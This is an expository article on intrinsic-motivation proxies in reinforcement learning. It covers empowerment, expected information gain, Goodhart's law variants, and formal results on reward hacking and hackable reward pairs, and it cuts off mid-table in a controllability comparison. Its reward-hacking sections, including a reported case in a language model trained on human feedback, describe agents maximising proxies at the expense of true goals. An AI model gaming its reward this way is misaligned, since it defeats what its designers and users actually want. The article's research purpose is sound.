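# When proxies for control and information gain come apart from their targets

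## Control, information and the quantities used to measure them

In artificial intelligence, intrinsic motivation is the practice of rewarding an agent for something other than success at an outside task. An agent, such as a robot, a video game character or a piece of software, receives observations and picks actions that change what it observes next. Designers often reward an agent for control over its surroundings or information about them. Neither can be measured directly, so the designer trains the agent to maximise a quantity that a computer can calculate, such as the number of different places the agent could reach or the size of its prediction errors. This quantity is the *proxy*, and the real control or useful knowledge the designer wanted is the *target*. A proxy has *transfer* if maximising it also brings the target to or near its maximum. Without transfer, an agent can maximise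 its proxy and still end up with less control or knowledge than it could have had.

### Why reward control or knowledge at all

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward. A *state* is the situation at one moment; for a robot in a maze, it might be the cell the robot occupies. The *dynamics* of the environment give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or a probability for each action. After every step the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. The reward usually comes from a task, such as points in a game, but an *intrinsic reward* comes from the agent's own experience or model of the world.

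In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) wanted one function that would serve any agent with sensors and actuators, for the practical reason that somebody otherwise has to design and tune a new task reward for every system. They also had a biological argument. An animal cannot learn from its own death, and evolution gets little feedback from deaths when it works on small populations, so a local signal of being well placed would help. Their candidates for such a signal were sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's social rank and money in a bank account, all of which give an agent more options. Players of the board game Othello had found something similar in "mobility", the number of moves open to a player, which is better to have more of, other things being equal.

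Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a survey also called *Empowerment*, point out a limit to this argument. If a task's goal lies in a state with few options, an agent that seeks options will not go there. They also distinguish seeking control from seeking knowledge. Unlike a curious agent, an agent that maximises control can settle in a good spot and leave the rest of the world unexplored.

### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

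The standard proxies for both control and knowledge use the same few formulas from Claude Shannon's information theory. The *entropy* of a random quantity $X$ is the uncertainty about its value before anyone looks:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$$

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, a fair eight-sided die has 3, and a certainty has 0. (Some papers use natural logarithms and count in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.) The *conditional entropy* $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains, on average, once $Y$ is known. The difference is the *mutual information*:

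$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Mutual information is symmetric, so it does not indicate the direction of causation. A barometer reading carries as much information about the weather as the weather carries about the reading, but moving the needle does not change the weather.

*Channel capacity* puts the direction back. Hold fixed the probabilities $p(y \mid x)$ with which each input produces each output, let somebody set the input freely, and ask for the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities could create:

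$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

Salge and colleagues insist that $p(y \mid x)$ here must describe what happens when the agent intervenes to set $x$. Frequencies from passive observation may instead reflect a common cause of $x$ and $y$.

### Empowerment

*Empowerment* is the capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's actions to its later observations. For a sequence of $n$ actions $A^n$ that starts in state $s$, and a sensor reading $S_{t+n}$ at the end of it,

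$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n} \mid s)$$

A robot on an open grid has five actions: north, south, east, west and stay. Each action leads to a different cell, and the robot can sense which cell it is in. The action determines the end cell, so $H(S \mid A) = 0$ and the capacity is the largest possible entropy of the end cell, $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. If walls block two of the moves, those actions leave the robot where it is, just as staying does, so only three end cells are possible and empowerment drops to $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits.

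Suppose the floor is so slippery that the robot ends up in one of the five cells at random whatever it does. The final cell still has 2.32 bits of entropy, but the uncertainty given the action is also 2.32 bits, so empowerment is 0. If each action instead works half the time and otherwise drops the robot on a random one of the five cells, the intended cell comes up with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. That leaves 1.77 bits of uncertainty given the action and an empowerment of about 0.55 bits. Making the actions half as reliable therefore removes about three quarters of the empowerment. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, describes empowerment as variety of outcomes combined with control over them.

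Empowerment computed over longer action sequences accounts for more distant states. In a 10 by 10 maze that Salge and colleagues reproduce, five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits in the worst cell, from which 11 cells are reachable, to 5.52 bits in the best, from which 46 are reachable.

The maximum in the formula can change the result substantially. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state and the last to another. If the agent picks actions uniformly at random, the mutual information between action and outcome is about 0.05 nats. Empowerment is 0.69 nats, or one bit, because the maximisation puts half the probability on the last action, making the two states the agent can choose between equally likely.

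The inputs counted in empowerment can be action sequences that the agent commits to in advance (*open-loop*) or policies that react to what it observes as it acts (*closed-loop*). Suppose a room has two doors, two buttons and a lamp that lights up red or green at random. When the lamp is green, button A opens the left door and button B opens the right; when it is red, the buttons are swapped. At the end, the agent senses only which door is open. If it must choose a button before the lamp lights, its open-loop empowerment is 0, because each button opens each door half the time. If it can look at the lamp first, it can always open the door it chooses, so its closed-loop empowerment is 1 bit. Salge and colleagues guessed in 2013 that the difference would be small in most settings, and nearly all the work they surveyed used the open-loop form because it is much easier to compute.

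A second distinction is easier to miss. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, separate *potential* from *effective* empowerment. They work with *skills*: policies that a label $z$ selects, so that different labels produce different behaviour. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between the label and a later state $S_+$ that a given set of skills $\pi$ actually achieves from a starting state $s_0$. Potential empowerment is the most that any set could achieve:

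$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi, s_0) = I^{\pi}(Z; S_+ \mid s_0), \qquad \mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi, s_0)$$

Potential empowerment is therefore a score for a place, while effective empowerment is a score for behaviour. In their example, a hiker on a mountain maximises potential empowerment by climbing to the summit, where every trail is open, and staying there. The hiker maximises effective empowerment by continuing to walk down, taking a different trail for each label. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper on measuring agency in AI systems, gives a football example in which a player with the ball in front of an open goal could send it anywhere but, preferring to score, would realistically only shoot. The literature calls both quantities "empowerment", but a result about one need not hold for the other.

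### Expected information gain

For knowledge, the classic measure is *expected information gain*, which Lindley, in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, introduced in 1956. Lindley had in mind experiments whose purpose is to learn about the world, with no decision waiting on the result. Let $\Theta$ be the unknown, with a prior probability for each possible value, and let $X$ be the outcome of an experiment $e$. The expected information gain is the entropy of $\Theta$ before the experiment minus its expected entropy afterwards:

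$$\mathrm{EIG}(e) = H(\Theta) - \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[H(\Theta \mid X = x)\big]$$

Expected information gain is the mutual information between the unknown and the outcome. It is an average over possible outcomes, so a single surprising result can leave an agent less sure than it was, though no experiment does so on average.

Suppose a pipe lies under one of four plots, each equally likely, so the uncertainty is 2 bits. A detector that reveals which half of the ground holds the pipe has an expected gain of 1 bit. Digging up one plot finds the pipe a quarter of the time and otherwise leaves three candidates, for an expected gain of 0.81 bits. Spinning a roulette wheel produces an outcome with over 5 bits of entropy but has an expected gain of 0, because the wheel has nothing to do with the pipe. The uncertainty about the pipe is *reducible* because more data would remove it, while the uncertainty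 about the next spin is *irreducible*. An agent that mistakes unpredictability for information will choose to watch the wheel over searching for the pipe.

Statisticians widely adopted the measure. *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) lists choosing prior distributions and designing experiments among the measure's uses.

In active inference, a theory that treats perception and action as a single process of updating beliefs, an agent scores each plan by its *expected free energy* and picks plans with low scores. The score is lower when the agent expects observations it prefers and when it expects to gain information. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) shows that empowerment or another intrinsic motivation can replace expected free energy while most of the framework stays the same.

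### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version, quoted in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), is that a measure stops being a good one when people start optimising for it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind this. Its examples come mostly from policy and statistics, but all four mechanisms can affect control and information too.

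*Regressional* Goodhart requires only that the proxy equal the target plus random error. Picking the highest proxy value then also picks a large error. Suppose an agent estimates the empowerment of many cells from a few trial runs each. The true values average 3 bits, and the errors are normally distributed with the same spread as the true values. If the agent heads for a cell with an estimate of 5 bits, the true value there is 4 bits on average. This is still better than a random pick, so the harm is mostly that the agent gets less than it estimated.

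With *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation moves the system into a region where the old relation between proxy and target no longer holds. In the maze, cells with high five-step empowerment also tend to be close to all the others, so empowerment is a decent guide to good positions. Lengthening the horizon raises empowerment, but Salge and colleagues point out that at 100 steps the agent can reach every cell from every other. All cells then score $\log_2 100 = 6.64$ bits, so empowerment can no longer be used to tell good positions from bad ones.

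*Causal* Goodhart occurs when an intervention raises the proxy by a route that bypasses the target. For example, a teacher can raise students' grades by altering them, without teaching the students anything. Salge and colleagues describe essentially the same problem for control, in which an agent is given a sensor that records its own past actions. Each of the $5^5 = 3125$ possible sequences of five actions then leaves a distinct reading, so empowerment rises to 11.6 bits in every cell of the maze, even though the agent can reach only the same places as before.

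*Adversarial* Goodhart involves someone else with different goals. For example, a firm might pay a supplier for each bit of uncertainty that the supplier's data remove from the firm's model. If the supplier makes up readings that agree with one another, the model's uncertainty falls and the supplier gets paid, but the firm has learned nothing about the world. Manheim and Garrabrant call such cases cobra effects, after the (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed the snakes.

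Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, add a rough order in which these failures appear as optimisation gets stronger: regressional, then causal, extremal and adversarial. A proxy may therefore track its target well in tests with a weak optimiser and still fail under a strong one, with little or no warning in between.

### Where the gap opens

The four mechanisms describe how a proxy diverges from its target under pressure. A formal definition sits between what a designer wants and the number a learning system outputs, so the divergence can arise in two places. The definition may not capture what the designer wants, or the number may not accurately measure the quantity defined.

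Here, *definition gap* means the difference between the target and the formal measure. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of an animal in total darkness that can produce a flash visible to its own eyes. Evolution for empowerment would keep both the eyes and the flash, useful or not, because the animal controls something it can see. Empowerment can also miss control that an agent does have. In a grid world with a box that the robot can push, Salge and colleagues show that empowerment rises near the box only if the robot can sense the box, even though its power to move the box is the same either way.

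Other gaps in the definitions concern time and value. Turner and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, object that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of horizon. They compare two small worlds, one in which the agent can secure an early and a late reward independently and one in which it cannot, and argue that empowerment fails to capture the difference. Ji and colleagues prove in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that, where states are continuous, a state can have unlimited empowerment and yet give arbitrarily little ability to adapt to a new reward. For example, a noiseless arm that moves within a single millimetre can reach endlessly many distinguishable positions, but few smooth rewards will differ much between them. Measures of information also lack a settled definition. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, found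 no general agreement on what qualifies as one.

The *estimation gap* is the difference between the formal measure and the number that the system computes. An agent rarely knows the true dynamics of its world, so it calculates empowerment or information gain inside its own model. Salge and colleagues therefore call the result the agent's approximation of its own empowerment. Shortcuts widen the gap. In the example with 100 actions, assuming that all actions are equally likely gives an estimate near zero when the true value is one bit. Large systems usually compute a variational lower bound, which never exceeds the true mutual information but may be far below it. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate the potential empowerment of a state this way, using the skills that the agent has learned so far. A state can therefore score low because it offers few options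 or because the agent has not yet learned to use the options available there.

More data, a better model or a longer computation can narrow the estimation gap, but only a change to the measure itself can narrow the definition gap. Even when empowerment is calculated perfectly, the flash stays in the dark. *Scaling Empowered Agents* restricts the measure by hand. For a Minecraft-like survival game, it counts only control over the agent's inventory, since an agent with empowerment over its health would get credit for being able to lower it. For each proxy in the following sections, the question is which gap causes the failure, because the two kinds of failure can look much alike until somebody tries to fix them.

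## General conditions for a proxy to improve its target

An agent that maximises a proxy chooses one option, such as a cell to stand in, an experiment to run or a policy to follow. A gap between proxy and target does harm only if it changes that choice for the worse. Let $T(x)$ be the target value of option $x$ and $P(x)$ its proxy value. Let $x^*$ be the option that maximises $T$ and $\hat{x}$ the option that maximises $P$. The agent's loss from using the proxy is $T(x^*) - T(\hat{x})$.

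### Proxies with a bounded error

Suppose the proxy never exceeds the target and never falls more than $d$ below it. Then

$$T(\hat{x}) \ge P(\hat{x}) \ge P(x^*) \ge T(x^*) - d$$

The first step holds because the proxy never exceeds the target, the second because $\hat{x}$ has the highest proxy value, and the third because the shortfall is at most $d$. So the agent loses at most $d$. A variational lower bound on mutual information fits this case if it is never more than $d$ too low, but proving this is usually the hard part.

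If the error can have either sign, the first step weakens to $T(\hat{x}) \ge P(\hat{x}) - d$ and the loss can reach $2d$. For example, suppose $d$ is 1 bit. Cell A has 3 bits of empowerment and an estimate of 2, while cell B has 1.01 bits and an estimate of 2.01. The agent picks B and loses 1.99 bits. An agent that gets only within $\varepsilon$ of the highest proxy value can lose another $\varepsilon$.

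Both guarantees are pessimistic, because an error that is the same everywhere costs nothing. Writing $g(x) = T(x) - P(x)$ for the gap at option $x$, a little rearranging gives

$$T(x^*) - T(\hat{x}) \le g(x^*) - g(\hat{x})$$

When an agent uses a proxy to choose between two options, only the difference between the proxy's errors on them matters. Suppose a left-hand room offers 3 bits of empowerment and a right-hand room offers 2, and the agent's estimator underestimates each by 1.5 bits. The estimates are 1.5 and 0.5, so the agent correctly goes left. Now suppose the agent practises in the right-hand room until its estimator misses only 0.1 bits there. The estimate for that room rises to 1.9, so the agent goes right and loses 1 bit of empowerment, even though its estimates are now more accurate on average.

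A proxy that is a strictly increasing function of its target has the same best option as the target, even if every proxy value is a thousand times too small. Ranking outcomes correctly is not enough when an action's outcome depends on chance. Suppose an agent can walk to a room with 2 bits of empowerment, or take a lift that stops with equal probability at a room with 3 bits or a room with none. Walking is better on average, by 2 bits to 1.5. A proxy equal to the square of empowerment ranks all three rooms correctly, but it favors the lift, with an average of 4.5 against 4 for walking. To rank every gamble correctly, a proxy has to equal the target multiplied by a positive constant, plus or minus a fixed amount.

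Bounja, Achchab and Sakat (2026), in *One-sided certification of surrogate near-minimizers*, show that checking the proxy only at the option the agent picked guarantees nothing. In their counterexample, $x$ ranges from 0 to 1, the true cost is $(M-1)x + x^2$, and the proxy cost is $M + (x-1)^2$. The proxy cost is lowest at $x = 1$, where both costs equal $M$. The true cost at $x = 0$ is zero, so an agent that picks $x = 1$ loses $M$, which can be arbitrarily large.

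Their remedy is to put an upper limit on the proxy's lowest value. Knowing that the true cost cannot go below zero does not help in the counterexample, because the proxy never falls below $M$ and nothing limits $M$. If the proxy's lowest value is at most $h$ above a floor for the true cost, and the proxy equals the true cost at the chosen point, the loss is at most $h$. The agent maximizes empowerment, so there the bound uses a ceiling instead of a floor. A robot with five actions can never have more than 2.32 bits of one-step empowerment. If its highest estimate is 2.2 bits and a test confirms that figure in the cell it chose, it has lost at most 0.12 bits, however bad its estimates were elsewhere.

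### Errors with heavy and light tails

Often the error has no known bound. One can instead treat it as random, write the proxy as the target plus the error, and calculate the target's average value among the options with the highest proxy values. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang) mostly assumes that the error is independent of the target. In that case, the average depends on the *tails* of the two distributions, meaning how quickly the probability of extreme values shrinks. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption, and the last row of the table covers this case.

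| Target | Error | What happens as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential, independent | The average target rises, then levels off below its maximum |
| Normal | Normal, independent | The average target keeps rising, though the proxy tells the top options apart less and less well |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law, independent | The average target rises, then falls back to what a random pick would give |
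| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail, independent | The proxy becomes an almost perfect guide |
| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail, independent | Among the top options, a higher proxy comes to mean a lower target |
| Exponential | Power law, largest where the target is small | The average target falls to its minimum |

An option with a low target value needs a large error to pass the cut. In the power-law rows, the expected overshoot grows in proportion to the error needed, so the options furthest above the cut tend to have low target values. If selection gets even stricter, the errors needed become so large that the target value hardly affects which options pass.

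These differences are large in practice. For a proxy whose correlation with the target is 0.99 across all options, the rough thresholds in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* imply that heavy-tailed errors make it risky to select more narrowly than the top 14%. With such errors, safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995. With normal errors, a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 remains informative until the agent is choosing roughly one option in 50 billion.

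Normal errors are not automatically safe, though. If the target has variance $a$, the error has variance $b$ and their covariance is $c$, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that for a high cut-off $m$

$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid P > m] \approx \frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\, m$$

The assumption that the target varies more than the error guarantees a positive fraction. Without it, the fraction can be negative. For example, with $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, the fraction is $-0.25$, so raising the proxy lowers the target even without heavy tails.

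In the heavy-tailed example, large errors occur mainly where the target is small. With a smallest error of 1 and a cut-off of 10, the average target is about 0.01 for a tail exponent of 3 and about 0.001 for an exponent of 4. The lighter tail, with exponent 4, lowers the average more because large errors are then so rare that it takes an especially small target to produce one.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues from these theorems that a harmful relation is the plausible default under strong optimisation, because nobody can show that a real error meets the favourable conditions or locate the breaking point in advance. But the theorems don't establish a default, because they only give outcomes for assumed distributions. Which distribution describes a particular proxy is an empirical question. For measures of information, the answer is partly known. Exact information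 gain about an unknown with $k$ possible values cannot exceed $\log_2 k$ bits, while squared prediction error has no upper limit.

### How often the true reward falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimising a proxy reward harder lowers the true reward. They generated small artificial worlds: open grids, grids with a cliff to fall off, branching trees, and worlds with random transitions between up to 512 states. For each world they drew two reward functions at random and took one as the true reward. They mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies, the closest nearly identical to the true reward and the furthest unrelated to it. They optimised each proxy increasingly hard, from near-random behaviour to the best possible policy for that proxy. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward first rose and then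 fell.

The figure depends on how they drew the rewards. People don't design proxies by mixing the target with random numbers, so the share could be higher or lower for proxies used in practice.

Their explanation for the fall is geometric. A policy's *visit frequencies* are the shares of time it spends taking each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The total reward is the sum of each frequency times the reward for that state and action, so it is linear in those frequencies. The achievable frequencies form a flat-sided shape with deterministic policies at its corners.

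Suppose a robot divides its time between rooms A, B and C. The true reward per hour is 0.4 in A, 1 in B and 0 in C, while the proxy reward is 1, 0.8 and 0. A robot that starts with equal time in each room earns a true reward of 0.47 per hour. The steepest way to raise the proxy is to cut the time in C and give two thirds of it to A and one third to B. When the time in C reaches zero, the robot spends 56% of its time in A and 44% in B, and its true reward has risen to 0.67. With no time left to take from C, the robot can only raise the proxy further by moving time from B to A, which lowers the true reward. It ends up spending all its time in A and earning 0.40, less than it earned at the start.

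Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this picture. Each reward is an arrow in the space of visit frequencies, and $\theta$ is the largest angle the designer thinks possible between the proxy's arrow and the true one. Training should stop once the proxy reward gained per unit of distance in this space drops below $\sin\theta$ times the length of the proxy's arrow. In the three-room example, the angle is about 47 degrees and the threshold is 0.55. The proxy reward rises by 0.75 per unit on the first stretch but only 0.14 on the second, so training stops at the edge, where the true reward is 0.67.

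In experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world, because it stops optimization as soon as *any* possible true reward within angle $\theta$ of the proxy would start to fall. If the real angle is larger than $\theta$, the guarantee no longer holds, and estimating the angle requires some independent access to the true reward. For control, that could mean testing a robot on a sample of tasks.

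Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, also find that limited optimisation can beat full optimisation. They study rewards that depend only on outcomes, under conditions in which optimising an arbitrary reward does far worse than acting at random. For example, an untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies there, but an extremely capable one with an arbitrary goal might rearrange everything around it. To make full optimisation safe, the designer would have to supply an impractically large number of bits about the true reward. How far this applies to intrinsic rewards depends on the target, because a fairly short formula can describe control over a sensor, but describing *useful* control requires specifying the many things people want.

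### Pairs of rewards that never conflict

The results so far allow some conflict between proxy and target but limit the resulting harm to the target. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when there is no conflict. They call two rewards *hackable* if some change of policy raises the total of one and lowers the total of the other. If no such change exists, the rewards are unhackable, and a change of policy that raises the proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

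Their main example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a true reward of 1 for each. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together. A proxy that ignores differences in value between the rooms can also be hackable or unhackable, depending on the true rewards. If those are 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen, a proxy that gives 1 for every room is unhackable. If the kitchen's true reward is 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, which now has a higher true reward than the other two combined.

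These safe proxies exist because the robot has only eight combinations to choose from. They disappear once an agent can randomise freely over its actions. Two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same total. This is because each total is linear in the agent's visit frequencies. An agent whose policy mixes its actions can shift those frequencies a little in any feasible direction, and unless the two arrows line up, some shift raises one total and lowers the other.

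Skalse and colleagues prove that, for finite sets of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither equivalent to the target nor constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects that theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit frequencies do not all lie on one line. It also proves a similar impossibility result for agents that plan inside a learned model of the world, but the result for finite sets has no counterpart in that setting. Agents that compute empowerment or information gain usually work inside such a model.

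Hackability is still a strict test, because it depends on whether a harmful switch between policies exists, not on whether training would ever make it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to only two policies, the optimised one and a reference policy, so the test becomes whether the two rewards rank them in opposite order.

### Guarantees relative to a reference policy

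In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking relative to a reference policy. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Average vehicle speed, for example, is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the reference policy. They found reward hacking in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, and in a language model trained on human feedback.

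The proposed remedy is to subtract from the proxy a penalty for moving away from the reference policy's visit frequencies. The penalty uses the *chi-squared divergence* $\chi^2$, which is the average of $(r - 1)^2$ over the reference policy's visits, where $r$ is the new policy's frequency for a state and action divided by the reference policy's. In all the environments tested, the penalised agents did better on the true reward than the reference policy.

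Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train against the worst true reward that would still have the assumed correlation $r$ with the proxy. Let $\Delta P$ be the rise in the proxy over the reference policy and $\Delta T$ the rise in the true reward, each in units of its own standard deviation under that policy. Their guarantee is

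$$\Delta T \ge r\,\Delta P - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - (\Delta P)^2}$$

With $r = 0.8$, a policy that raises the proxy by 0.5 at a divergence of 0.5 is guaranteed to improve the true reward by at least 0.1. For a policy that raises the proxy by 1 at a divergence of 4, the lower bound is $-0.24$, so the policy could be worse than the reference. The guarantee covers only policies that stay within what the reference policy visits, because the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward can be anywhere else.

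In five test environments, the newer method generally beat the earlier one on worst-case reward, which is not very surprising because it was trained to maximise something close to that. A more useful finding is that the earlier method's software still let agents go to places the reference policy never visited. The network that estimates the frequency ratios had too little training. Training it longer reduced the problem considerably, so at least part of the failure was an estimation gap.

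### Which results hold for intrinsic rewards

The results on bounded errors, ordering and tails require only one target value and one proxy value per option. An option can be a whole policy, so these results apply to any intrinsic reward. The results that use visit frequencies also require the reward to depend only on the current state and action and to stay the same throughout.

Potential empowerment meets this condition because each state has a single value once the dynamics and horizon are fixed, and an agent can receive that value like any other reward. If the agent keeps updating its model, the values change too, and a guarantee holds only for the version of the model that produced them.

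Information gain is not linear in how often the agent visits each physical state, because the gain from a scan depends on what the agent already knows. If a pipe is buried under one of four plots, the first scan of half the ground gives 1 bit, and repeating that scan a minute later gives nothing, although the detector and the ground are unchanged. The standard fix is to include the agent's beliefs in the state. "Standing here, with four plots still possible" and "standing here, with two left" are then different states, each with a fixed expected gain from a scan. Total information gain becomes linear in the visit frequencies over these larger states.

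Skalse and colleagues and Karwowski and colleagues both assume finitely many states. A fixed number of steps with finitely many possible readings produces finitely many beliefs, so both sets of results still apply. An agent free to randomise therefore has no safe proxy for information gain except those that rank policies exactly as information gain does or rank them all equally. The stopping rule also applies, but mostly in theory, because it needs visit frequencies for every belief the agent could reach, and twenty steps with two possible readings each already give over a million sequences of readings.

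Laidlaw and colleagues say that their results extend to infinitely many states, so adding an agent's beliefs to the state poses no formal problem for correlated proxies, but it does weaken the results. A reference policy reaches only a small share of the beliefs an agent could hold, while an information-seeking agent earns its reward by reaching new ones. The penalty for departing from the reference policy discourages this, and the results guarantee nothing for beliefs the reference policy never reaches.

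Effective empowerment fails the condition even when the state includes beliefs, because it depends on the policy as a whole. Suppose an agent has two equally likely skill labels and two places to go. Under one policy, label 1 leads left and label 2 leads right, and under another the directions are swapped. Each policy has an effective empowerment of 1 bit. If the agent secretly flips a coin to decide which policy to follow, its final position no longer indicates the label, and effective empowerment is 0. If effective empowerment were the expected sum of a fixed reward for each state and action, the coin flip would give the average of the two policies' values, which is 1 bit.

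Without linearity, a proxy can also be unhackable while ranking policies differently from its target. For example, if the target is effective empowerment and the proxy is the same quantity capped at 2 bits, the proxy never falls when the target rises, so the pair is unhackable. The rankings still differ because the proxy gives the same score to all policies above 2 bits. Such a pair cannot exist when rewards are fixed and agents can randomise freely.

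One common way of training skills partly restores the fixed reward. It uses a *decoder*, a network that guesses the label from the state the agent reaches, and rewards the agent when the decoder gives the right label a high probability. While the decoder is frozen, the reward is fixed for each label and state, so the visit-frequency results apply. Each update to the decoder changes the reward, so any guarantee has to be worked out again.

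## Empowerment compared with controllability

Calculating empowerment exactly removes estimation error, but empowerment as defined can still differ from the control it is meant to measure. Control engineers use an older definition, under which a system is *controllable* if suitable inputs can bring it to any state. Empowerment depends on how many outcomes an agent can produce and tell apart, so which of two machines gives more control can depend on the definition used.

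### Rank, energy and the Gramian

The engineers' test is simplest for a linear system, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the agent's input. If $x_t$ lists the state variables at time $t$ and $u_t$ lists the inputs, then

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t$$

The matrix $A$ describes how the system moves by itself, and $B$ describes how the inputs push it. A push has the effect $B$ at once, $AB$ one step later, and so on. After $T$ steps the agent can therefore move the state along the columns of

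$$C_T = \begin{bmatrix} B & AB & \cdots & A^{T-1}B \end{bmatrix}$$

The *rank* of this matrix is the number of independent directions among its columns. The system is controllable in $T$ steps exactly when the rank equals the number of state variables. If the rank is lower, the agent can't reach some states, no matter how much effort it uses.

The rank shows only whether the system is controllable. Engineers measure how difficult it is to control with the *controllability Gramian*, $W = C_T C_T^\top$. The energy of an input is the sum of its squares over all the steps. The states an agent can reach from rest with one unit of energy fill an ellipsoid, and the eigenvalues of $W$ are the squared lengths of its half-axes. Moving the state one unit along an axis takes energy equal to 1 divided by that axis's eigenvalue, so movement takes more energy when the eigenvalue is small and is impossible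 when it is zero.

Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo (2013), in *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks*, describe a network that passes the rank test but is uncontrollable in practice. The agent pushes the first node in a chain, and each node passes half its value on to the next. With ten nodes, moving the last one by one unit takes 262,144 times as much energy as moving the first. According to *A practical guide to methodological considerations in the controllability of structural brain networks* (2019), models of brain networks are also controllable from any single region, but reaching some states requires extremely large inputs.

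### A higher score with less control

Suppose two machines each move a tool over a table. On the first, a unit push east-west or north-south moves the tool one unit. On the second, a unit push east-west moves it three units, but the north-south motor does nothing. The squared gains, which here are also the eigenvalues of the Gramian, are 1 and 1 for the first machine and 9 and 0 for the second. Both machines measure the tool's position with random errors of variance 1.

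With unlimited power, either machine could produce endlessly many distinguishable positions, so the calculation needs a power budget $P$. Each direction then acts as a separate channel. For squared gains $g_i$ and powers $p_i$, *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) gives the standard formula for the capacity, here in bits:

$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i p_i \le P}\ \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \log_2(1 + g_i p_i), \qquad p_i^* = \max\!\left(\frac{1}{\nu} - \frac{1}{g_i},\, 0\right)$$

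We choose $\nu$ so that the powers add up to $P$. Engineers call this solution *water-filling* because it matches how an amount $P$ of water settles in a tank with an uneven floor, where the floor under direction $i$ has height $1/g_i$. The water fills the deepest parts first, which correspond to the strongest directions. A direction whose floor stays above the waterline gets no power.

With a power budget of 2, the first machine splits its power evenly between the two directions and gets half a bit from each, for a total of 1 bit. The second puts all its power into east-west movement and gets $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 19$, or about 2.12 bits. The second machine therefore has more than twice the empowerment of the first, even though it can't move its tool north or south and the first can move its tool anywhere.

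This happens because of the 1 inside the logarithm. A direction with a zero eigenvalue contributes $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits, and a strong direction elsewhere can more than make up for the missing bits. But the determinant of the Gramian is the product of the eigenvalues, so a single zero eigenvalue makes the determinant zero.

The ranking reverses when the power budget $P$ exceeds 32. The first machine has $\log_2(1 + P/2)$ bits of empowerment and the second has $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + 9P)$, so at $P = 32$ both have 4.09 bits. At high power, each doubling of $P$ adds nearly a bit for the first machine, which has two working directions, but only about half a bit for the second, which has one. Empowerment is therefore higher with full control when power is high relative to noise.

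The table adds a third machine, whose north-south motor works but is very weak.

| Measure | What it describes | Gains 1 and 1 | Gains 9 and 0 | Gains 9 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, budget 2 | Distinguishable outcomes, in bits | 1 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Rank | Directions the agent can move at all | 2 | 1 | 2 |
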